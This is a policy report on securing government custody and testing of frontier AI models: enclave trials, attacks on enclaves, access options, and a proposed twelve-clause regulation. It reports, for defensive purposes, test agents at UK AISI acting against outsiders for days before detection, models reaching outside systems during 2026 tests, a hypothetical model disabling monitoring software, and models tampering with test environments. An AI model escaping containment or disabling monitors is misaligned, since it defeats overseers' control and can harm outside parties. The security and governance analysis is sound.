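| Location | Huawei's building in Britain | HPE's building outside Russia | Government database |
| Custody | Huawei kept the code; officials got the findings | HPE kept the code; Russia could get the findings | Government holds the reports |
| Control over people | British security vetting | HPE's supervision | Chinese authorities decide who has access |
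| Link to offensive operations | The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also hacks | Echelon also tested for the FSB | State security can get the reports |

Keeping the code on company premises protected it from a break-in at a government agency, but governments that hack could still learn of its flaws. This was true even in Britain, where GCHQ could have had an interest in leaving some flaws unfixed because Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013. But British networks relied on the same equipment, which gave GCHQ a strong reason to have the flaws repaired, and the centre reported what it found to Huawei and the network operators.

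The NSA, whose director decides which AI models fall under the American pre-release review, has a similar conflict. It helps to protect US government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. Dakota Cary, one of the researchers who studied China's rule, compared that rule to making American companies report flaws to CISA and then having the NSA and the CIA "partner with CISA on that vulnerability database" (The World (2024)). The United States has no general law of that kind. Involving the NSA also makes sense, because its staff break into networks themselves and are well placed to judge how well a model can do it.

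American agencies also use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws they discover. Officials from several departments weigh the intelligence value of keeping a flaw secret against the danger to everyone who uses the software. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the process as designed to be transparent and generally favouring disclosure. The process's charter has been public since 2017, but individual decisions are mostly secret, and agreements with companies or foreign governments can restrict what officials disclose.

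The NSA's record of handling software flaws is mixed. In 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows instead of keeping it secret. But it had used an earlier Windows flaw for years, and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the hacking tool it had built to exploit that flaw. Criminals and foreign states later used the tool in attacks around the world, including the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

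The equities process covers software flaws, so it would probably apply if a model under review found one in a widely used program. It was not designed to decide whether the NSA's hackers may use the model itself to look for ways into foreign networks. The limits on officials' use of models under Executive Order 14409 are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they forbid this use. Encryption and isolated networks would not prevent it, because the NSA's staff would be authorised to log in.

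## Testing a model without handing it over: the UK enclave trial

Officials who can log in to a model can usually run whatever they like on it. In 2024 UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried a stricter arrangement, in which a test could run only after both the government and the developer had approved its code. The test ran inside a secure enclave, which is meant to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. This design lets a government test a model without receiving the weights or showing its test questions to the developer.

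Governments have good reasons to keep their test questions from developers. Questions about biological weapons can reveal which methods officials worry about most. A developer that has seen a test may also train its next model on it, even by accident, which makes the results less meaningful. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and others that found strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing ways of testing private models were particularly bad at protecting the evaluator's secrets.

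### From agreement to results

Both sides used public stand-ins for their secret material in the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which OpenAI released publicly in 2019, instead of its own models. UK AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, instead of its confidential tests.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the set-up. Each organisation ran a server that held its "secret" material and a fake version in the same format. The enclave was on a rented machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI. The test then went through five steps:

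1. A researcher studied the fake model and fake questions, and wrote test code that worked on them.
2. The researcher submitted the code, with rules on what material it could use, when it could run and who would get the results.
3. Staff at UK AISI and Anthropic reviewed the code and rules separately. They could check which software the enclave was running and read a shared log of everything done in the project. Both organisations then signed their approval.
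4. Their servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the enclave ran the approved code.
5. The results went only to the researcher who had proposed the test. The enclave shut down and erased what was left.

With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Most of that time went on reaching agreement, while moving the files, running the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a looser figure of "under two hours" for running the evaluation. The shorter timings are probably more accurate because they come from the people who ran the trial.

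The trial hid only part of each side's information. Anthropic could not see the questions, but it could read the evaluation code that fed them to the model. In a real test, that code might show how a government words its prompts, how many attempts it gives the model and how it marks the answers. The researcher could not see the weights but could see the model's whole architecture. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but a frontier model's architecture would be a trade secret.

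### How an enclave protects both sides

On an ordinary rented computer, whoever controls the machine can read its memory. An enclave prevents this partly through **memory encryption**. Each time the enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in working memory, so someone who copied that memory would get only scrambled data. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops.

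The second protection is **isolation**. The processor keeps other programs, including the cloud company's management software, out of the enclave's memory. Engineers also remove remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and block or restrict outgoing messages, so that the software inside cannot send secrets out.

**Remote attestation** lets someone check from a distance what the enclave is running. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a fingerprint of the next layer before launching it, and the chip signs the full set of fingerprints.

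Each party compares these fingerprints with the ones it expects. That only helps if it knows which software produces them, so the software's makers should publish source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical file. (Huawei's reviewers struggled for years with this problem of build equivalence.)

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is harmful. A program that printed out the model's weights would pass every check. The last protection is therefore **joint approval**, which means the enclave runs code only if both sides have read and signed it. Whoever rents the enclave has one extra power, which is to switch it off.

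Suppose UK AISI wants to ask a model which enzyme copies DNA, and both sides have approved a program that sends the question to the model and returns the answer.

UK AISI's computer first sends the enclave a random number. The enclave sends back a signed report containing that number, the software fingerprints and a new public key. Because the report includes the random number, nobody could have prepared it in advance. UK AISI's computer checks everything in the report, including the signature, and encrypts the question so that only this enclave can read it. Anthropic's computer makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

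Inside the enclave, the program decrypts the model's weights and UK AISI's question, runs the question through the model and gets the answer "DNA polymerase". It encrypts the answer for UK AISI, and the enclave shuts down. UK AISI has the answer but not the weights. Anthropic knows that the approved program ran, but has seen neither the question nor the answer. The cloud company has handled only encrypted data, though it can tell how long the job took.

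### What five questions to GPT-2 can show

Beers and Toner say the trial showed that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce shared control over a test. They think the basic research problems are solved, but that the largest models will need a lot of engineering. They conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for keeping outside researchers away.

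The people who ran the trial said it was, to their knowledge, the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. They said its main result was a baseline for how long it takes to reach agreement.

OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial "did not accomplish the central milestone" of protecting two organisations' real secrets. The trial used GPT-2, which nobody had a reason to steal, and Anthropic's security staff did not have to decide whether to trust an enclave with the company's most valuable files. The published account describes no attempt to break in, so the trial is not evidence that the enclave would have withstood one.

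### The Google trials of 2026

OpenMined and Google say that in August 2026 outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's private models, in an enclave on Google's cloud (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased questions that no model had ever processed. They came from the industry group MLCommons and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute separately used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators did not see the weights, and Google did not see the questions or the model's responses.

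OpenMined's software now partly solves the problem of visible test code. Either side can hide parts of its code, and the software checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The other side can then be fairly confident that the hidden code isn't being used to steal anything.

Google's model didn't fully fit this scheme. Rewriting it to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so some of its code was neither open to inspection nor covered by the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild all of the enclave's system software, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation reports.

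Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to check the evidence that the cloud was secure. The evaluators were trying to hide their questions from Google, so the usual argument for enclaves, that a cloud company has little reason to conspire with a chip maker against its customer, was weaker here. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, but a government with classified questions would want somebody else to run the machine, or at least to verify it.

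Other products are at an earlier stage. The company OPAQUE has published an open standard that ties model weights to approved hardware, so that a copy should not work on other hardware. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). NIST has a project with OpenMined to run evaluations on the same software as the British trial.

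The trade association techUK (2026) reported that UK AISI, its parent department and the National Cyber Security Centre were starting a joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure. The government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, invited responses from specialists in this kind of hardware and others.

### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers published attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026. In the physical attacks, someone with access to the server fits a fairly cheap device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data. Several current designs encrypt the same value in the same memory location to the same pattern every time, so an attacker can gradually work out what repeated patterns stand for and, in some cases, recover the key that signs attestation reports. The attacker could then use that key to forge a report for a fake enclave, and both sides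 would send their secrets to the fake enclave.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing, power use or the order in which a program reads its memory. Chip makers can often block these attacks with updates, or programmers can write code that gives fewer clues. Physical attacks are harder to block, and chip makers have tended not to promise that their enclaves will stop them.

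This weakens Trask and colleagues' argument, in their account of the 2024 trial, that either party could host the enclave because attestation would protect the other. Whoever hosts it has physical access, so a developer could try to read the government's questions, and an agency could try to take the weights. A guarded data centre belonging to neither is safer, though both then depend on its guards and technicians.

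Both also have to trust the chip makers. The lowest layer of software in these processors is secret, so nobody outside these companies can rebuild or fully inspect it. Trask and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this layer is the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to tamper with one customer's copy. Users can also refuse to send data to a chip running an outdated version of it. But attestation would prove nothing if the manufacturer's signing keys leaked.

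### Frontier-sized models and deeper tests

Scale is a more immediate problem. The Google trials used a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so holding it would require at least 25 such chips. Every chip would need attestation, and the links between them would need encryption. The timing of traffic between the chips might also reveal details of the model's design. The team behind the 2024 trial said this timing problem still needed research.

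Running a model in an enclave may slow it only slightly. Both trial reports put the slowdown from an H100 enclave at under 5%, citing Nvidia, which sells the chips, but neither measured it on a large cluster. Staff time could be a bigger burden. In the 2024 trial, people spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on one simple test. At that rate, 50 changes to the code would take about 22 hours of meetings, and experienced testers often change their methods as they learn about a model. Approving one general program that accepts any question would avoid most of these meetings but give less control over what the testers ask.

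The British trial only had the model answer questions, but some tests need more access. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, good evaluations require a version of the model with reduced safeguards, the ability to switch other protections on and off, and a way to train the model further. An enclave could probably support all of this, because it can run any code that both sides approve.

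The difficulty is deciding what may leave the enclave. A full record of a model's internal activity would reveal a lot about its design. Even the scores the model gives to possible next words can reveal its hidden dimension, which is the width of its internal layers. Encryption doesn't help if the approved program sends those scores to the tester. The two sides would have to limit the amount and detail of the results that leave the enclave, which could make some research impossible.

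Hacking tests are even harder to run in an enclave, because agents usually need tools and a network to attack, while an enclave depends on having few connections to the outside. Engineers could build a simulated network inside it. Trask and colleagues speculate in a 2026 paper that an enclave could also stop a model that tampered with its test environment, because the fingerprints would no longer match. However, the attestation they describe takes fingerprints as the software loads, so catching a model that changed its surroundings later would require further checks during the test.

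### Other ways to give access

A developer loses its secret no matter where the weights are stolen, so it matters whose security the developer has to rely on. The main alternatives differ in whose security that is and in what the tester gives up.

| Way of testing | Whose security protects the weights | Who can see the questions | What else the tester loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | The developer's | The developer, unless it keeps a promise not to look | Most access to the model's internals |
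| Visit to the developer | The developer's | Probably the developer | Time, and the freedom to use its own computers |
| Copy in a classified facility | The developer's and the agency's | Only the agency | Easy help from the developer's engineers |
| Enclave | The developer's, the chip maker's and the host's | Only the agency, unless an attack succeeds | Quick changes to the test, and some detail in the results |

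Querying a model remotely creates no new copy of its weights, but if the agency loses its login details, a thief could use the model or imitate it. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risk of model theft as medium for testers who can only query a model and high for those who can read its internals. The ratings draw on workshops with industry and other experts. Google funded the work. It covers private evaluators, not government regulators, but the attacks are much the same. The report recommends hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically, which would suit an agency too.

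For the tester, the larger drawback of remote queries is that the questions reach the developer's computers in readable form. UK AISI has asked for guarantees that companies won't log them. Google says such promises and contracts have long kept outside tests confidential. That may be true, but a tester can't easily check, and an honest company could still leak questions into its training data by mistake.

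**Testing at the developer's site** avoids giving the agency a login that someone could steal. It also suits tests of a model's internals, since the weights can stay where they already are. But a government could not reasonably type classified questions into a company's computer. The visits could also be awkwardly long, because UK AISI's most thorough tests can take several weeks.

**A copy in a classified facility** hides the testers' questions from the developer and lets testers retrain the model freely. It also puts a second set of weights at risk from the agency's own insiders. The agency would need enough hardware and skilled engineers to run the model. UK AISI considers regular technical discussions with the developer essential to good testing, and these are harder to hold if the developer's engineers lack security clearances.

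An enclave is most useful for running a fixed set of secret questions that testers can prepare in advance, and much less useful for a team that wants to spend a month exploring an unfamiliar model.

### How UK AISI protects what it receives

Enclaves are still experimental, so UK AISI's usual work depends largely on ordinary security measures. According to an AISI post, Anthropic and OpenAI have given the institute in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

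The institute described its precautions in October 2024. It follows the government's procedures for commercially sensitive information and adds measures of its own. It hires people to try to break into its development systems, strengthens the security of staff devices, and has security professionals on hand for incidents. Staff work in separate groups, each with a list of named members, and see only what their role requires. The institute gives a code name to each main AI company and to each round of testing before a model's release.

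These measures are sensible. The code names, for example, should help if somebody overhears a conversation or sends an email to the wrong person. AISI says government experts helped it build its systems to a "robust security standard", but the post does not name the standard or the kind of attacker it should stop.

The July 2026 incident, in which test agents acted against outsiders, tested some of these defences. AISI had put the agents in virtual machines separated from its other systems, and none of them tried to break out. Within an hour of an alert, the security team stopped the tests and isolated the machines. It also cut off staff access to the most capable models. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI acknowledged that general network monitoring had caught them, and that monitoring built for the test could have caught them sooner.

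The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, announced that the institute had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and most testing could resume.

UK AISI has a strong incentive to test models securely. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Its access to new models already looked uncertain in September 2026, when the White House asked to test them first.

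## What a regulation could require of the receiving agency

UK AISI chose many of its own security measures, and most of the AI laws and bills described above would let other agencies do the same. A regulation could instead list what an agency must do before, during and after it receives a developer's material. One possible version has twelve clauses:

1. The agency may request only what it needs for a stated purpose.
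2. It may not take a copy if it can read, query or test the material elsewhere.
3. It must protect each kind of material to a named standard, with the strictest standard for model weights.
4. An independent assessor must certify the agency's system before sensitive material arrives.
5. Only named and vetted staff may have access, and their access must expire.
6. The agency must log every access, keep the log where those staff cannot alter it, and review it promptly.
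7. It must test models in an environment that they cannot use to reach outside systems.
8. Contractors, other agencies and foreign governments must accept the same duties before they receive anything.
9. The agency must delete the material, including backups, by a date it sets on receipt.
10. It must tell the developer within 24 hours if it has good reason to suspect a breach.
11. An outside auditor must test these arrangements every year.
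12. After a serious failure, developers may pause transfers until the auditor confirms that the agency has fixed the problem.

### Standards the rule could borrow

An auditor needs more specific requirements to check than these sentences provide. In the United States, the obvious source is NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, because federal agencies already use its low, moderate and high baselines.

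FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, applies the same catalogue to commercial cloud services that agencies use. Its baselines are slightly longer than NIST's, with 156 controls for low-impact systems, 323 for moderate and 410 for high. FedRAMP would matter if an agency rented its test environment, but it covers only the cloud company's security measures, so certifying Microsoft's cloud could not have made up for the OCC's poorly protected administrator account.

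Classified systems follow a separate rule, CNSSI 1253, which also draws on NIST's catalogue but rates the need for secrecy, accuracy and availability separately. This suits model weights, since an agency could tolerate a week without access to them but not losing control of them. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 covers the walls, alarms and soundproofing of secure rooms, and their shielding against stray radio signals. The Defense Department's Impact Level 6 covers cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. An agency can keep unclassified weights on a classified system, so it could use these protections without classifying the developer's property.

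NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned overlays, which are sets of adjustments to the standard controls, for AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST (2025) proposed that the developer overlay map existing controls to what developers produce.

Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, and the project page listed nothing more advanced at the start of December. None of the five overlays is meant for a government body that tests somebody else's model, so a regulation could direct NIST to write a sixth. The regulation should also add CIRCIA's words "or any successor document" when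 it cites an overlay, since NIST renamed the whole project in October 2026 after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

### Requesting less and keeping less

Limiting requests probably takes the fewest resources of the twelve duties. Article 78 of the EU AI Act already limits authorities to requesting what is "strictly necessary", but the authority decides what that means. A better clause would require the official to record the purpose of a request and why a smaller one would not be enough, so that an auditor could check the reasoning later. NIST's catalogue helps little here, because its controls for limiting collection are about personal data.

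The drawback is that officials may not know what to ask for. Someone investigating how a model escaped its test environment cannot always tell in advance which log matters. The clause should therefore let officials read a wide range of records but copy only what they need.

A regulation could include a clause against the agency taking unnecessary custody of models and sensitive AI information, and the American bank regulators' statement of July 2026 could supply some of the wording. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the risk of having no such rule with Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

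Someone who reads a document on the developer's premises takes no copy away but may still remember it. Software can retain less, because both sides can inspect a program, as Lawfare points out, and check that it keeps only what the job requires. A test in a secure enclave would therefore satisfy the clause well, if the questions are prepared in advance.

An agency without its own copy depends on the developer to keep the evidence intact. The rule could require the developer to preserve each document for a set number of years, while the agency keeps only a hash, a digital fingerprint of the document that would expose any later change. Charnock and colleagues note that wider outside access can also take up a developer's staff and resources.

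The same arrangement makes deletion easier. Agencies often keep files because a court or an auditor may want them, but an agency has less reason to keep its copy if it has the fingerprint and the developer must preserve the original. The regulation would have to set a deletion deadline, say how that deadline fits with the law on destroying government records, and require written confirmation. It would not need to specify a deletion method, because NIST's SP 800-88 explains how to wipe or destroy different kinds of storage.

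### How much protection each kind of material needs

One level of protection would not suit everything an agency receives. Suppose an extra security measure costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. It would prevent an expected loss of only $50,000 a year for an incident report whose theft would do $5 million of damage, but $10 million a year for a set of weights whose theft would do $1 billion. These damage figures are guesses, although $1 billion is close to what a recent model costs to train.

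A moderate rating therefore seems reasonable for a single incident report. But a thief who took all the reports from a server holding 200 of them would also do $1 billion of damage, so the high baseline would be a better minimum for a collection.

Model weights need stronger protection than either baseline requires. Neither baseline requires an agency to keep data on an isolated network or to physically limit how fast data can leave. Both measures belong to SL4 on RAND's scale.

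The limit on outgoing data protects model weights because they are so large. Suppose the hardware lets out 1 gigabyte a day, enough for more than 100 million words of test results. A thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to send out a 2,000-gigabyte model. Even if the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, sending them would take 500 days. The same limit would barely protect documents, since a 5-megabyte security plan would use only half a percent of one day's allowance.

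SL5 is far more demanding. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft, an overlay on SP 800-53, requires a network with no outside connections and a separate zone for weights that runs only approved and signed code. The rooms must meet much of ICD 705, and nobody may be alone in them. Links between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the data.

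The draft is for AI companies. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A national security agency would start with the advantage of secure rooms and cleared staff, whereas Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company's own vetting could ever be good enough.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about timing. It argues that governments and companies could already build SL5 facilities for running finished models, using proven technology such as data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. But these facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would frustrate testers who change their tools every day. Such facilities would suit an agency that runs a model for years better than one that wants to examine it for a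 month.

Few agencies could justify building such a facility alone, but a testing agency may be able to borrow space in an existing one. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*.

Whichever level applies, an assessor should confirm that the agency meets it before the material arrives. Hurel and colleagues recommend the same for private evaluators. The main drawback is delay, which can itself weaken security. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that some federal agencies used uncertified services when FedRAMP fell behind with its authorisations. An assessor should therefore certify a test environment once and recheck it periodically, instead of starting again for each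 model.

### Staff, logs and contractors

NIST's catalogue requires agencies to screen staff but lets them decide how thoroughly. For model weights, a regulation could require a security clearance and two people present whenever someone copies or moves them. Vetting can take months, as it did at the Huawei centre, and good testers are scarce and expensive. The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would have to spend some of that money on security staff.

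The OCC's logs contained signs of an intruder for months before anyone recognised them, so the logging clause has to include a deadline for review. Software could raise an alert within minutes, and a person could check the rest within a working day. NIST's catalogue already covers what to record and how to protect the records. Most of the extra cost is for staff, because somebody has to be on call at night. The developer could also receive its own feed of connections and data volumes, without the test questions.

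Contractors need to follow the same rules as the agency because an attacker will look for whoever protects the information least well. CSIS warns that each new partner or cloud connection in the national laboratories' AI work gives attackers another way in. It proposes keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

A rule could apply SP 800-171, NIST's standard for sensitive but unclassified government information, to contractors' own computers. The rule should not rely on contractors' own claims that they comply. The US Defense Department used to let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules, until audits in 2019 found missing multifactor login and poor protection of sensitive information. Mitch and colleagues report that many contractors now need an outside assessment to win certain contracts.

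A foreign government is unlikely to accept American auditors in its offices. It could still agree in writing to follow a named security standard, delete the material by a set date and report breaches. The developer should be told about the transfer beforehand. These requirements would slow cooperation between allies. Letting the foreign officials query the model or read the results remotely would avoid much of the negotiation.

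### Containing the models under test

Several models reached outside systems during tests in 2026, both at UK AISI and in the developers' own work. OpenAI has since changed its practice, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to continually test their own containment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

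An agency could adopt similar rules. The environment would block every outgoing connection unless someone had approved it, which NIST's moderate and high baselines already require of ordinary systems. It would contain no real passwords or API keys. Before loading each new model, staff would practise stopping a test and measure how long it took.

Existing standards do not go much further than this. NIST wrote its network controls mainly with human attackers in mind. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures against them to a later version. A model that is good at finding unknown flaws may find one in the firewall, so a physically separate network is the safer choice for the most capable models.

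Cutting a test off from the internet makes it less realistic. Officials learn less from a test of hacking skill if the model has nothing lifelike to attack, and building a convincing imitation of the internet takes skilled engineers. When the model runs on the developer's computers but uses tools on the agency's network, the regulation should require the two sides to name, before the test begins, who will watch the model and who can stop it.

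### After a breach

The American bank regulators promised to warn banks within 72 hours of learning which ones a breach affects. A stricter clause would start the clock when the agency has good reason to suspect an intruder on any system that holds developers' material. The agency would then have to warn every developer on its register, even if it did not yet know whose files the intruder had opened.

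Some of those warnings would be false alarms. An intruder could also learn from a leaked warning that the agency has noticed the intrusion, so developers would have to keep warnings confidential. These drawbacks are fairly small compared with the benefit of hearing about a breach a few weeks sooner.

Fining an agency makes little sense, since it mostly moves public money from one account to another. Mitch and colleagues found that the American regimes they studied rarely punish. These regimes usually demand a plan for fixing the problem by certain dates, and some can withdraw a privilege if that fails. FedRAMP, for example, can suspend a cloud company's authorisation. An agency could similarly lose the privilege of receiving copies. Some banks informally stopped sending copies to the OCC after its breach, and supervision continued. The clause should stop transfers without stopping inspections,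 and urgent warnings about danger should continue, by telephone if necessary.

### Who could check compliance

Brundage (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. A developer has the same difficulty judging an agency's claims.

The RAND study is the best available guide to who should check compliance, although it concerns companies. Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security field. The researchers concluded that organisations are less likely to comply fully without independent checks. In health care, regulators at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. When regulators began auditing a sample of these organisations,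 they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

Outside checks can fail too. In the payment card industry, some assessors' scanning tools missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. The health regulator at one point had just 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. The study also had too little public data to establish which regime produces the best security, so its evidence concerns compliance more than resistance to hackers.

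Three regimes have been proposed for AI developers. A government regulator could inspect them and try to break into their systems, a programme like FedRAMP could authorise those that sell to the government, or an industry body could certify its members. Government inspection is the easiest to adapt to agencies, because inspectors general already have the legal access, and they or a hired team could stage attacks on the AI systems. FedRAMP's use of outside assessors would also work, provided the agency did not choose and pay its own assessors. Certification by an industry body would be a poor fit, because AI companies would be judging the agencies that examine them.

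Another candidate is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The draft Great American AI Act would have it examine how well model weights are protected, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Adding the words "including copies held by federal agencies" to the bill would make clear that the review covers the government too.

### Three items under the same rule

The table applies the clauses to an incident report, a login for a reduced-safeguard version, and a copy of the weights. The numbers are suggestions and do not come from an existing standard.

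| | Incident report | Remote access to a reduced-safeguard version | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency holds | A two-page summary | Logins and test results | The weights and any retrained copies |
| Minimum protection | Moderate for one report, high for a collection | High | SL4, in a classified facility |
| People with access | 10 officials | 10 testers with hardware keys | 5 cleared staff, working in pairs |
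| End date | 90 days after the developer fixes the weakness | Last day of the test | 30 days after receipt |
| Notice to the developer | 24 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Suppose a model switches off a company's monitoring software for two hours. Officials need to know what happened, how serious it was and whether it could happen at another company. The exact steps the model took can stay with the developer, where an official can read them. After the developer fixes the weakness, the agency deletes the report and keeps only a general record of the incident.

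When an agency tests a model remotely, a thief would want its access keys. Each key should work only from the test network and expire when the test ends. Requiring the agency to report a stolen key within an hour is worthwhile because the developer can cancel it within minutes. The agency should also protect the test results, which may include working instructions for an attack. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results as high risk for accidental exposure, though less useful for rebuilding a model.

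Before it receives weights, an agency would have to show that remote queries, a visit and an enclave would all be inadequate. It might be able to show this if its testers needed to retrain the model many times on classified material. It would then need a certified facility, either its own or another agency's. The agency would have to list every retrained copy in its register, since each is about as valuable as the original. At the end, staff would wipe or destroy the drives while one of the developer's engineers watched.

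### Objections to the rule

A developer that expects a bad test result could claim that the agency's network is not secure enough. Companies' own policies already give them wide discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied 12 companies' policies and found that most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, such as whether to pause development.

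Once an independent assessor had certified an agency, a developer could not refuse on security grounds to share material with it. During a pause, the developer would still have to let officials inspect the material on the developer's premises. A company that protects its weights at SL3 should not be able to insist on SL5 from the government, though it could fairly ask for more than SL3 if the agency kept several companies' weights in one place. Under a voluntary system, a developer could still decline without giving any reason.

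Small agencies may struggle to comply. Mitch and colleagues found that small health providers had difficulty with the required risk assessments, and that security rules deterred some small firms from defence work. A state emergency office that receives a few AI reports a year could have similar trouble, and would do better to read them on a larger agency's system. A break-in there would expose more, but one well-funded system is easier to defend and audit than 20 poorly funded ones. A state might reasonably worry that a later federal administration would cut off its access, but it could guard against that by keeping its own short summaries.

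The objection about public scrutiny is partly right. If an agency never takes a copy, or deletes it after 30 days, journalists cannot request it under records laws. The developer's preserved original would help a court but not the public, because those laws do not cover a private company's files. The regulation should therefore require the agency to write a summary without dangerous details, keep it permanently and publish it. It should also protect staff who report a supervisor for using the security rules to hide a safety finding.

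The draft SL5 standard is public, and its acknowledgements include the head of security at OpenAI, a deputy head of security at Anthropic and a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA. People with that much to protect evidently thought that the benefits of open criticism outweighed the risk of helping attackers, which may also worry some officials. An agency that follows a published standard can still keep its network diagrams secret, add measures that it does not announce, and withhold an audit finding until it has fixed the weakness.

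Emergencies are harder to plan for. Suppose a developer calls on a Saturday night to warn that hackers are using a stolen model against hospitals. Officials could take the call and look at the evidence on a shared screen without breaking any of the clauses. If they needed a copy at once and no certified system was available, a senior official could waive certification for 72 hours, but the duties to log access, contain the model and report a breach would still apply. The auditor should review every waiver afterwards, because an agency tired of waiting for its certificate could otherwise call each new request an emergency, much as some agencies bypassed FedRAMP.
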